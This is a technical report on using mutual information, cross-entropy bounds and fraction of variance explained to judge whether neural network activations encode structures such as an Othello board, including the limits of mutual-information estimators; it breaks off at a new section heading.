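# Mutual information and reconstruction error as evidence of internal structure in machine learning systems

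## What do mutual information and reconstruction error measure, and what are they taken to show?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers and passes it to the next. Nobody chooses in advance what those numbers stand for. To find out, researchers often train a second model to recover something from them, such as the grammar of a sentence or the original input. When the second model succeeds, they tend to conclude that the network contains a corresponding structure. They report the success either as mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, or as a low reconstruction error, which means that the second model's output closely matches what it was trained to recover.

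An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer. If the input is text, each position has its own activation. A network's representation of an input is the activations it produces for that input, considered as carriers of information.

### A board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The transcripts list only the squares on which the players moved, and the model received neither the rules nor any picture of a board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Since a legal move has to trap at least one opposing disc,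 this low error rate could mean that the model keeps track of which discs lie where.

To test this, Li and colleagues took the 512 numbers, or activations, that the network computes at a given layer after each move and trained a classifier to predict from them whether each square was empty, black or white. A classifier that always answers "empty" is wrong on about 47% of squares. Theirs, a small network with one hidden layer, was wrong on 1.7% of held-out cases when it used the seventh of the eight layers. They write that an accurate classifier suggests that the activations encode the feature it predicts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats accuracy on unseen inputs as strong evidence for an internal board.

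Any model that someone trains to recover something from a representation is a decoder. A decoder that predicts a chosen property, such as the colour of one square, is a probe. A decoder that rebuilds the original input, or the state of the world that produced it, is an inverse model; one that recovered the whole list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations would be an example. The boundary is loose, because 64 probes that together give the full position amount to an inverse model of the game. (In robotics "inverse model" also means a map from a desired outcome to the action that brings it about. That is a different thing and not the one meant here.)

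### Entropy, mutual information and cross-entropy

Entropy is the average surprise at learning the value of a variable. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For example, an Othello square might be empty in half of all positions, black in a quarter and white in a quarter. Finding it empty then carries 1 bit of surprise and finding either colour carries 2 bits, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

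Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable lowers the entropy of another. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the standard formula, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. Suppose an activation shows whether our square is occupied but gives no information about the colour. No uncertainty remains if the square is empty, and 1 bit remains if it is occupied, which happens half the time, so the average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits. The square's entropy is 1.5 bits, so the mutual information between square and activation is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit. The measure is symmetric, so smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke. It is zero when the variables are independent.

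Nobody can read the remaining entropy directly off a 512-dimensional activation. Researchers therefore train a decoder that outputs probabilities and compute its cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that it gives to the correct answer. The best possible decoder in our example gives an empty square probability 1 of being empty and splits its bet evenly between black and white on an occupied one. Its cross-entropy is 0.5 bits, the same as the remaining entropy. Now take a poorer decoder, which on empty squares gives "empty" a probability of only ½ and is otherwise the same. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit. Subtracting from 1.5 gives an apparent 0.5 bits of information, half the true amount. On average over all cases a decoder's cross-entropy can never fall below the remaining entropy, so the subtraction yields a lower bound on mutual information. (With finite data even this takes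 some care.)

Many papers instead report plain accuracy, which is easier to understand but also easier to misread. In our example, the best decoder names the right state for 75% of squares even though the activation contains nothing about colour, because it gets every empty square and half of the occupied ones right. Something similar happens in the real game. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a predictor that is given the player who placed each disc but never simulates a flip. It names the state of a square correctly 80% of the time. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the 512 numbers in an Othello-GPT activation, gets 74% on the same task.

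### Squared error and the fraction of variance explained

When the target is a number or a vector, the usual measure is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the guesses and the true values. If the true values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a decoder guesses 3, 4, 6 and 7, the squared error is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2. Whether 2 is small depends on how much the true values vary. Always guessing their mean, 5, gives a squared error of 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, is one minus the ratio of the decoder's error to this error, here 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. Some papers call the same quantity explained variance or R². A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. The score can also be negative. A decoder that guessed 8, 6, 4 and 2 would have a squared error of 80 and an FVE of −3. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* interprets negative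 values as reconstructions worse than the mean.

FVE and cross-entropy are closely related. Both measure how much better a decoder does with the activation than without it. Garg considers a decoder whose prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centred on its guess. Its cross-entropy equals its squared error up to scaling and a constant, so training it to lower one also lowers the other.

Reconstruction error gives more weight to directions with more variance, whereas mutual information does not depend on a direction's scale. For a vector, the squared error adds up over perpendicular directions, so the overall fraction of variance explained (FVE) is an average of the FVE in each direction, weighted by that direction's share of the total variance. Imagine activations with 100 such directions, one of which holds 70% of the variance. A decoder that recovers this direction perfectly and guesses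 the mean on the other 99 scores 0.70, while one that recovers the 99 perfectly and guesses the mean on the large one scores 0.30. If the remaining variance is spread evenly, each small direction contributes about 0.003, so a decoder could miss the one direction that tracks what a researcher cares about and still score almost the same. Multiplying a direction by a thousand greatly changes its weight in the FVE but leaves the mutual information unchanged.

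Researchers also use FVE to score descriptions of activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. Together the two models form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, explains that the score is the similarity of the rebuilt activation to the original. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an independent attempt on the language model Qwen that reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version, which used five times the data. An FVE of 0.70 does not by itself show which 70% the text preserves. It is compatible with the lopsided example above, although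 nothing suggests that Qwen's activations look like that.

### Four claims that rest on the same score

A probe that correctly predicts the state of 98% of Othello squares might support any of the following claims. This classification is original to this report, but most of its distinctions appear separately in published work.

1. Presence: the activations carry information about the board.
2. Access: a simple decoder can extract that information.
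3. Organisation: the information sits in the parts that the researcher names, for instance one direction in the activations for each square.
4. Use: the network relies on that information when it picks a move.

A system contains information about something whenever the mutual information between the two is greater than zero. This condition is easy to meet because, as Yetman points out, almost everything correlates with almost everything else in some way. A street map of Toronto carries information about the streets, and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so the raw input has the highest possible mutual information with the board before the network has computed anything. No later layer can add to it, because processing a signal never creates new information about its source (a theorem known as the data-processing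 inequality). *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying whether language models represent upcoming choices, accepts that the activations of any deterministic network contain no information that the input lacks, and so focuses on how the network organises and uses the information in the input.

Access depends on the decoder as well as the activations. Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong. The information was present either way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that when a linear probe fails, the structure may still be there in a form that such a probe recovers badly. Access also depends on how the researcher labels the target. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled the squares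 as "mine" and "yours" relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black and white, and then found the board linearly encoded. In Garg's replication, a linear probe with such labels gets almost 99% of squares right. People care about linear access because the next layer of a network starts, roughly speaking, by taking weighted sums, so the network could plausibly read in one step whatever a linear probe can. That is a reason to take access seriously, but it doesn't show that the network actually uses the information.

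Describing a network's internal organisation means specifying where information is held and in what form. A whole activation can contain the state of a game board even if no single neuron or direction represents any one square. A part of a network can also share a great deal of information with a named variable without computing it. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (Roxlo and Reece, 2018) describes an example from particle physics, a network trained to distinguish collisions that produce stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark, from ordinary background events. Physicists designed a variable for the same task, the stransverse mass, which involves a search over all the ways of dividing the missing momentum between two unseen particles. Roxlo and Reece computed the mutual information between individual neurons and this variable, scaled so that 1 means each determines the other, and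 found a neuron in the second hidden layer with a value of 0.31. However, that neuron was described fairly well by a weighted sum of just five inputs, namely the missing momentum and the momentum and angle of each of two particles. The network seemed to be learning a simpler pattern than the stransverse mass, even though the neuron shared information with it.

The claim that a model uses the information is usually the most important one, and a decoder's score supports it least. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, note that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. They say probes can properly be used to establish that information is present, but not to claim that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows that the correct answer can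 be recoverable from a model's activations even when the model answers wrongly. On trials where a language model chose the wrong answer out of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on its final layer still picked the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. A standard formula converts that accuracy into roughly 2.3 nats of information, out of a possible 3.9 if the candidates are equally likely. The paper treats the figure as a rough proxy, since selecting only the failed trials may change the entropy of the answer.

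Even when a probe can easily decode a variable, the network may not use it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku. Linear probes decoded some of the puzzle variables with about 90% accuracy by the final step, yet removing the directions the probes had found had about the same effect as random controls. After probing Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues edited its activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match, which is a different kind of evidence from the probe's score.

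Yetman would not call an internal state a "representation" until something like use is established. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Positive mutual information meets only the first condition. Machine learning researchers use the word "representation" far more loosely, and some disagreements about what networks "represent" are probably about which of these claims is being made.

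### From a good score to a structure

The argument that a network contains some structure S has two premises. The first is that a decoder recovers S from the network's activations with a good score, and the second is that it would not have done so unless the network contained S. The conclusion can matter for whether the network understands something, since *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) makes having an adequate internal model of a system part of understanding it. Researchers can check the first premise by running the decoder on fresh data. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the second premise.

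It is also hard to tell whether a score is good. Garg proposes comparing it with a floor, which is what some simple description of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input allows. One test case is scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. A probe of scGPT explained 0.81 of the variance in a biological quantity on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13 respectively, and the ceiling was 0.97 for both. As a share of the distance from floor to ceiling, the two results are close, at 57% and 52%.

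Three rival explanations can produce a good score without the claimed structure, and an argument from decoding has to exclude each of them.

A network's architecture alone may let a decoder recover information about the input. Even a network with random weights passes its input along in scrambled form, and a decoder can unscramble some of it. When Li and colleagues ran their nonlinear probe on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, it erred on 26.2% of squares at the seventh layer. The error rate was 47% for always answering "empty" and 1.7% for the trained network, so nearly half of the improvement over the constant guess was available before any training. Li and colleagues rightly treat the gap between the random and trained networks as the comparison that matters.

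Data leakage is overlap, or a shared shortcut, between the training and test data that lets a decoder score well without reading the claimed content from the representation. A random split can cause overlap. If it puts one of two successive positions from an Othello game in the training set and the other in the test set, the decoder is tested on a board almost identical to one it has already seen. Shortcuts are harder to spot. Garg re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A classifier that saw only counts of words and letter sequences in the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Language models had role-played those conversations to display each attribute, so the text itself contained the answers. Garg notes that the chatbot may still have an internal picture of its user, but these scores cannot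 show that it does.

The decoder may instead compute the result itself. The rules of Othello fit in a short program, so a powerful enough decoder could compute the board from activations that merely list the moves. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) keeps its main probes linear because more expressive ones risk learning the target function instead of reading out what the model has already computed. A decoder can also add information from its own training. A verbalizer is a language model, so it already has a great deal of knowledge about the world before it is given any activations. It might recover the original text from the activation and then infer a plausible explanation from that text, as any reader could. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies find such failures severe and prevalent in existing verbalizers.

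## How is mutual information estimated, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

Mutual information depends on the true probability of every combination of label and activation, which nobody knows for a trained network. Researchers have only a finite sample, often a few thousand activations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions each. Most settle for the lower bound from the previous section, since they have already trained a decoder.

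### A lower bound from cross-entropy

Let T be the label, such as the state of an Othello square, and R the activation. Write p(t|r) for the true probability of label t given activation r, and q(t|r) for the probability that the decoder assigns. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive the bound in a few lines. The entropy of T that remains once R is known, H(T|R), is the average of −log p(t|r). Since p equals q times p/q, the logarithm splits in two:

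H(T|R) = average of [−log q(t|r)] − average of log[p(t|r)/q(t|r)]

The first average is the decoder's cross-entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, which is zero if they agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Putting this into I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R) gives

I(T;R) = H(T) − cross-entropy + divergence

and, because the divergence cannot be negative,

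I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy.

In the Othello example of the previous section, the poorer decoder found only 0.5 of the 1 bit that the activation held. It gave an empty square only a ½ probability of being empty, so its divergence from the truth there is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. On an occupied square the divergence is zero. Half of the squares are empty, so the average divergence is 0.5 bits, which is the amount the decoder missed.

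A good score on held-out data therefore shows that the activation carries at least that much information, but a poor score doesn't show that it carries little. The divergence could account for the whole shortfall, and nobody can compute it without knowing p. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-scoring probe they can find. Others disagree because they want probes to measure something besides total information.

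Subtracting one lower bound from another is riskier. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model whose activation for a word depends on the rest of the sentence, with a control that had only the word itself. As long as each activation identifies its word, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the control does. Yet BERT got the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. Each probe has its own divergence, so the difference between two estimates reflects differences in both information and divergence. The same problem affects any claim, based on a better probe score, that one layer holds more information than another.

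The cross-entropy must be measured on examples the decoder was not trained on. A decoder that has memorised its training labels has a cross-entropy near zero on them, so the formula would return nearly all of H(T) even if the activations were random numbers. The held-out average also has sampling error, and *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) gives a standard margin for it. If the decoder's loss on one example never exceeds F, then with probability 1 − δ the true cross-entropy lies within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the average over N examples. If the decoder gives every label a probability of at least 1%, F is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and the margin at 95% confidence is 0.20 nats for 1,000 examples and 0.06 for 10,000. This is a worst case and real errors are usually smaller, but a bound of 0.1 nats from a small test set is still weak evidence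 that the mutual information is above zero.

### From squared error to bits

The same argument converts a fraction of variance explained, or R², into bits. Suppose that T is a single number with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and variance V. Its entropy is ½ log(2πeV). Let M be the decoder's mean squared error, and turn each guess into a probability distribution by drawing a bell curve of variance M around it. The cross-entropy of these curves comes to ½ log(2πeM). Subtracting leaves ½ log(V/M), and since M/V is 1 − R²,

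I(T;R) ≥ −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits.

An R² of 0.7 thus guarantees at least 0.87 bits, less than the one bit needed to answer an evenly balanced yes-or-no question without error. An R² of 0.9 guarantees 1.66 bits and 0.99 guarantees 3.32, so raising R² from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much to the bound as raising it from 0 to 0.9. If T and R are jointly Gaussian and the decoder is the best possible one, the bound equals the mutual information.

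The formula needs T to be Gaussian, because a Gaussian variable has the largest entropy of any variable with the same variance. For other targets, it can overestimate the information. A target that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has only 1 bit of entropy, yet with an R² of 0.99 the formula would imply that the activation holds 3.32 bits about it.

The formula for a single number also can't be applied to the overall R² of a vector, because vectors with similar overall R² can have very different bounds. Suppose a vector has 100 independent Gaussian directions. If they have equal variance and a decoder explains 70% of the variance in each, the bounds add up to 87 bits. If one direction holds 70% of the total variance, and the decoder explains 99% of the variance in that direction and none in the others, the overall R² is almost the same, at 0.69, but the bound is only 3.3 bits.

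### When accuracy and bits disagree

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five variants of a vision-language model to produce intermediate vectors before answering questions about images. They fitted a linear probe to predict the correct letter, A to D, on 191 multiple-choice questions from the 2,048 numbers the model uses to produce its answer. For the variant trained with noise in its inputs, the probe was right on 66.0% of held-out questions, against 25% for random guessing. Its cross-entropy was 1.307 nats, while the entropy of the labels was 1.267 nats (less than the 1.386 of four equally common letters, because A and B were correct far more often than C and D). Subtracting the cross-entropy from the label entropy gives a lower bound of −0.04 nats, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. Another variant's probe was slightly less accurate,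 at 64.9%, but gave a positive bound of 0.145 nats.

Accuracy depends only on which letter gets the highest probability, whereas cross-entropy also depends on how high that probability is. Suppose a probe picks the right letter 66% of the time, always gives its pick the same probability, and divides the rest equally among the other three letters. If it gives its pick 66%, its cross-entropy is 1.01 nats and the bound is 0.25. If it gives its pick 92.5%, the cross-entropy rises to 1.31, because the correct letter gets only 2.5% whenever the probe is wrong. Giving its pick 29% also results in 1.31, because the correct letter then gets only 29% even when the probe is right. Either overconfidence or underconfidence could therefore produce the published pair of numbers.

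Overconfidence seems at least as likely an explanation as hesitancy, which Zhang and colleagues favour. Each probe had 2,048 inputs and only about 153 training questions. Logistic regression can usually separate its training examples perfectly in that setting, which leads to extreme probabilities on new ones. Hesitancy also cannot explain the cross-entropies above 1.9 nats in two of the other variants, because assigning 25% to every letter would give a cross-entropy of only 1.386 nats.

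In either case the negative bound was a fault of the probabilities and not of the activations. A decoder that copied the probe's picks and gave each of them 66% would have secured the 0.25 nats, give or take the sampling error of 191 questions. (The same conversion from accuracy to information lies behind the figure of 2.3 nats in the previous section.)

Conversely, an activation can carry information without making a decoder more accurate than a constant guess. For example, if the probability that a square is empty varies between 60% and 95% depending on the activation, "empty" is always the best guess.

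### Counting and nearest neighbours

Researchers sometimes want to estimate the mutual information itself rather than a lower bound, or to estimate it between two vectors with no obvious decoder. The oldest method is to divide each variable's range into bins, count how often each combination of bins occurs, and use the observed frequencies as the probabilities in the definition of mutual information.

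This overestimates. Chance makes counts uneven (ten tosses of a fair coin usually don't give exactly five heads), and uneven counts look like lower entropy. With N samples, an entropy computed from counts is too low by about (m − 1)/2N nats on average, where m is the number of possible values. Mutual information is H(T) + H(R) − H(T,R). With K labels and L bins, the first two terms are too low by (K − 1)/2N and (L − 1)/2N. If the variables are independent, all KL combinations can occur, so the third term is too low by (KL − 1)/2N, and it enters with a minus sign. The sum of the three errors is

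(K − 1)(L − 1)/2N nats.

For 5 labels, 40 bins and 1,000 samples, this is 4 × 39/2,000 = 0.078 nats, or 0.11 bits, between independent variables. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) derives the bias that arises when estimates use a fitted model of neurons' firing instead of bins. The first-order effects of errors in the fitted parameters average out, but the second-order effects leave a bias that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of data.

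The usual correction, called Miller–Madow, subtracts this bias. It works while most combinations hold several samples each. Dividing each of two dimensions into 40 bins gives 1,600 bins, so with 1,000 samples, many samples are alone in their bin. A bin with one sample appears to determine its label completely, so the estimate rises towards H(T) whatever the true value is. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tried four corrections on partitions of the activations of small networks. When there were nearly as many bins as samples, the Miller–Madow correction subtracted 5.4 bits on average and pushed estimates below zero. The other three corrections left the estimates close to the maximum. Estimates of this kind also underlie some contested claims about how layers change during training.

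A shuffled-data null gives a more direct check. The researcher pairs each activation with the label of some other example, which destroys any real relation, then runs the same estimator with the same bins. The true mutual information is now zero, so whatever the estimator returns is bias. In the example above, the shuffled data would give about 0.11 bits, and repeating the shuffle a few hundred times would show how much the estimate varies by chance. An estimate of 0.12 bits on the real data would then be no evidence of a relation, while 0.5 bits would probably reflect a real one. If each occupied bin holds only one sample, the real and shuffled data both give nearly H(T), which makes the failure easy to see.

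Subtracting the null corrects the bias only approximately, because the bias is different when the variables are dependent. If each bin contained only one kind of label, the estimate from counting would be almost exactly right, and subtracting 0.11 bits would make it worse. Shuffling also destroys every relation between activation and label, including any that comes from a shortcut in the data, so comparing against the null cannot distinguish a shortcut from the structure a researcher has in mind.

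Nearest-neighbour methods adapt the bin size to the data. For each sample, the estimator finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where two samples are close only if they are close in both variables. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance in each variable alone. If the variables are independent, samples that are close in one are usually far apart in the other, so these counts are large and the estimate is low. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on synthetic distributions whose mutual information is known. In one to three dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than trained neural estimators, especially when the true value was high, and needed less computation.

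Activations have far more than three dimensions, and Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* why this makes estimation hard. If telling values apart takes ten steps along each axis, a space of D dimensions has 10^D cells, and an estimator without further assumptions needs many more samples than cells. They put the practical limit for traditional methods at around ten dimensions, counting both variables together.

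### Trained critics

Neural estimators replace the bins with a critic, a network that takes a pair (x, y) and returns a score. It trains on true pairs, where x and y come from the same example, and on mismatched pairs, where they come from different ones. The more the two variables depend on each other, the easier it is to tell the two kinds of pair apart. MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, adjusts the critic to maximise

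average score on true pairs − log(average of e^score on mismatched pairs).

With unlimited data, the estimate cannot exceed the true mutual information, whichever critic is used. It equals the true value when the critic's score for a pair is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the pair occurs and how often it would occur if the variables were independent.

The second average is the weak point because a few rare pairs can dominate it. Suppose one mismatched pair in 10,000 scores 20 and all others score 0. The exponential of 20 is almost 500 million, so the average is about 48,500 and its logarithm is 10.8. A sample of 10,000 mismatched pairs has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare pairs. The average is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the estimate is 10.8 nats too high. One variant, SMILE, caps the scores in this term, which makes the estimate vary less, but the estimate is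 no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

InfoNCE gives a critic one x and a batch of B candidates for y, only one of which belongs to that x. The critic assigns each candidate a probability of being the match. The estimate is log B minus the cross-entropy of these predictions, much like the bound for labels at the start of this section. Cross-entropy cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed log B. For a batch of 128 the limit is 7 bits, and raising it by one bit requires doubling the batch.

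More data does not always help. When Foresti and colleagues used InfoNCE to estimate the mutual information between two scalar variables, the average error fell from around 3 with 100 samples to just over 1 with 2,000, then hardly changed up to 10,000. A larger critic made little difference. Estimators built on diffusion models, which learn to generate the data, did better at high mutual information, but they needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when they had too few. Foresti and colleagues conclude that each family of methods beats the others in some settings. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network on 625,000 synthetic distributions with known mutual information to predict the value, with an interval, directly from a sample. They report good accuracy on distributions unlike those used in training. It is hard to check whether a real network's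 activations differ too much from the training distributions for the estimate to be accurate, because their true mutual information is unknown.

### What a finite sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their result applies to any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N independent samples, where N is at least 50. If the computed value is at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99 for every possible distribution of the two variables, then it will be no greater than 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96, whatever distribution the samples come from. This ceiling is 23.4 nats (33.8 bits) for 10,000 samples and only 47 bits for a million.

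The proof relies on the fact that the number of rare values a variable has cannot be determined from N samples. Suppose 10,000 draws from a source are all different. The source might have 10^100 possible values, or only some tens of billions, which would keep its entropy modest but still make repeats unlikely. Since both sources produce the same kind of sample, a procedure that has to be right about both cannot give a value above the entropy of the smaller one. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so the same limit applies to it.

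Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) state in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE converges with far less data.

The theorem hardly matters for most probes. A label with four values, for example, has at most 2 bits of entropy, far below the ceiling. The theorem matters for inverse models, which reconstruct high-entropy targets. A whole Othello board could hold up to 101 bits (64 squares with three states each), and a paragraph of text can hold more. The cross-entropy bound has the same problem because it requires H(T), and the theorem's proof works by showing that a large entropy cannot be certified from a sample. A researcher can estimate the entropy of text with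 a language model's cross-entropy, but if the model is imperfect, that estimate is too high, and subtracting the decoder's cross-entropy from it no longer gives a lower bound.

The theorem limits what can be guaranteed, but an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information by taking one fitted model's cross-entropy for X alone and subtracting another's for X given Y. They tested this on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, with 3,000 training steps and 128 new pairs at each step. All values are in nats.

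| True mutual information | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of cross-entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE stops at its upper limit of ln 128 = 4.85. The last column makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since its models were themselves Gaussian, although replacing them with a slightly wrong family gave almost the same results. The settings of every estimator were also tuned with knowledge of the right answer. On real text, the method found 120 bits between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. When the pairs were shuffled, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the shuffled results indicate an error of a few bits, which is small compared with 120 bits but too large to support a claim about a single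 label.

### High dimensions with simple dependence

Abdelaleem and colleagues accept that no estimator works for every distribution, but argue that mutual information is easier to estimate in many high-dimensional datasets than the number of dimensions suggests. They claim that if two vectors of 500 numbers depend on each other through only ten underlying quantities, the number of samples required depends mainly on the ten, not the 500.

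They generated such data by passing ten pairs of correlated variables, which shared 4 bits, through random neural networks with 500 outputs each. From 256 samples they recovered nearly the right value. This is consistent with the theorem, whose ceiling for 256 samples is about 23 bits.

The procedure adds several checks to an ordinary critic. The researcher stops training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, because after that the critic starts to memorise, and reports the training estimate from the same point. The researcher also enlarges the critic's internal summary of each vector until the estimate stops rising, then splits the data into two parts, three parts and so on up to ten, and repeats the estimate on each part. If the estimates change along a straight line as the parts get smaller, the researcher can extend the line to infinite data and attach an error bar. If they follow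 a curve, the researcher reports a failure.

This method matched or beat plain InfoNCE on a standard suite of 40 test distributions. For two 50-dimensional Gaussian vectors that share 1.62 nats, for instance, it gave 1.60 ± 0.03, while plain InfoNCE gave 1.40. It also did well on pairs of distorted 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The images in each pair share only the identity of the digit, so their mutual information is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. With about 16,000 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

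The method fails when the dependence is spread across many underlying quantities. Abdelaleem and colleagues kept the total at 4 bits but divided it among 100 quantities, and even 100,000 samples recovered only part of it. With 500 quantities, no reliable estimate was possible. They also warn that if the critic is poor, the estimate can be wrong even when the line looks straight. For photographs in 3,072 dimensions, estimates settled quickly when the critic started from a network already trained to recognise images, but were still rising at around 100,000 samples when the critic was trained from scratch.

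A later audit casts more doubt on whether a simple dependence is enough. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) re-examined their earlier work on protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids. They had used critics to test whether such a model loses information about interactions among three or four mutations faster than information about simpler effects. The first run gave a contrast of −0.107, which suggested that it does, but a second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017. Changing how they formed the mismatched pairs, while keeping the same trained critics, moved the underlying estimates by 0.30 to 0.35 nats. At the last layer, these estimates were only 0.66 to 1.00 nats before the change.

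They then built a test with a known answer. A single Gaussian number moved a vector along one direction, and everything else in the vector was noise. The vectors had 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, like the activations of two protein models, and there were 7,352 training samples. The dependence was simple, and at one of the signal strengths the true value was only 0.59 nats. MINE and two variants with capped scores all recovered materially less than the test required. Their results were stable across random seeds, so repeating the runs would not have revealed the error. A critic given the direction recovered 93% of the true value in the larger space and 99% in the smaller one. But giving it the direction also reduced its input to one number, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other critics failed because they had to find the direction or because they had too many inputs. The audit tested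 standard estimators without Abdelaleem and colleagues' checks, in spaces about ten times larger than their synthetic ones, so the two sets of results can both be right.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also fitted ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, to the real activations of a protein model. It explained 0.98 of the variance in the effects of single mutations. If those effects were Gaussian, this R² would imply at least about 2 nats of information, while the three critics gave estimates between 0.95 and 1.21 nats at the last layer. The effects may well not be Gaussian, and the researchers warn against treating the two scales as one. Still, if the effects are even roughly Gaussian, an ordinary linear probe established more information than any of the trained critics did.

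## Why can mutual information fail to tell one layer from another?

Even if mutual information could be computed without the estimation errors described in the previous section, it might be the same for every layer of a network. Each layer usually applies a fixed rule to the previous layer's output, and that rule usually sends different inputs to different activations. When it does, the layer loses no information, and rearranging the information, however thoroughly, doesn't change the mutual information.

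### The data-processing inequality

Let T be some property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word. Let R₁ be a network's activation at one layer and R₂ its activation at the next, which the network computes from R₁ alone. There are two ways to add up the information that R₁ and R₂ jointly carry about T. Starting with R₁, the total is I(T;R₁) plus whatever R₂ adds for someone who already has R₁. That is zero, because such a person could compute R₂. Starting with R₂, the total is I(T;R₂) plus whatever R₁ adds for someone who already has R₂, which cannot be negative. Both routes give the same total, so

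I(T;R₁) = I(T;R₂) + what R₁ adds ≥ I(T;R₂).

This is the data-processing inequality. The two sides are equal if R₁ adds nothing to R₂, which is the case whenever R₁ can be worked out from R₂. A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output, so anyone who knows the function can in principle recover the input from the output. An injective layer therefore preserves all the information about the input and every property of it. For a discrete input X, this means the mutual information I(X;R) equals the entropy H(X) at every such layer.

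Suppose a layer replaced each sentence's activation with a unique, arbitrary serial number. Nobody could determine a sentence's grammar from its number without a complete list matching numbers to sentences. Yet the numbers would carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do.

If the input X varies continuously, its mutual information with a layer's activations R, written I(X;R), can be infinite. For example, let X be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let a single neuron output tanh(X). A larger input to tanh always gives a larger output, so the output determines X exactly. Identifying which thousandth of the range contains X takes about 10 bits, identifying which millionth takes about 20, and the number of bits grows without limit as the intervals shrink. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews proofs that I(X;R)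 is infinite for continuous inputs and many common activation functions, including tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU. If researchers instead treat their dataset as the complete list of possible inputs, most networks give each example its own activation, and the mutual information is the logarithm of the number of examples. In both cases, the mutual information is the same for each layer, so it cannot distinguish between them.

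### Where networks really lose information

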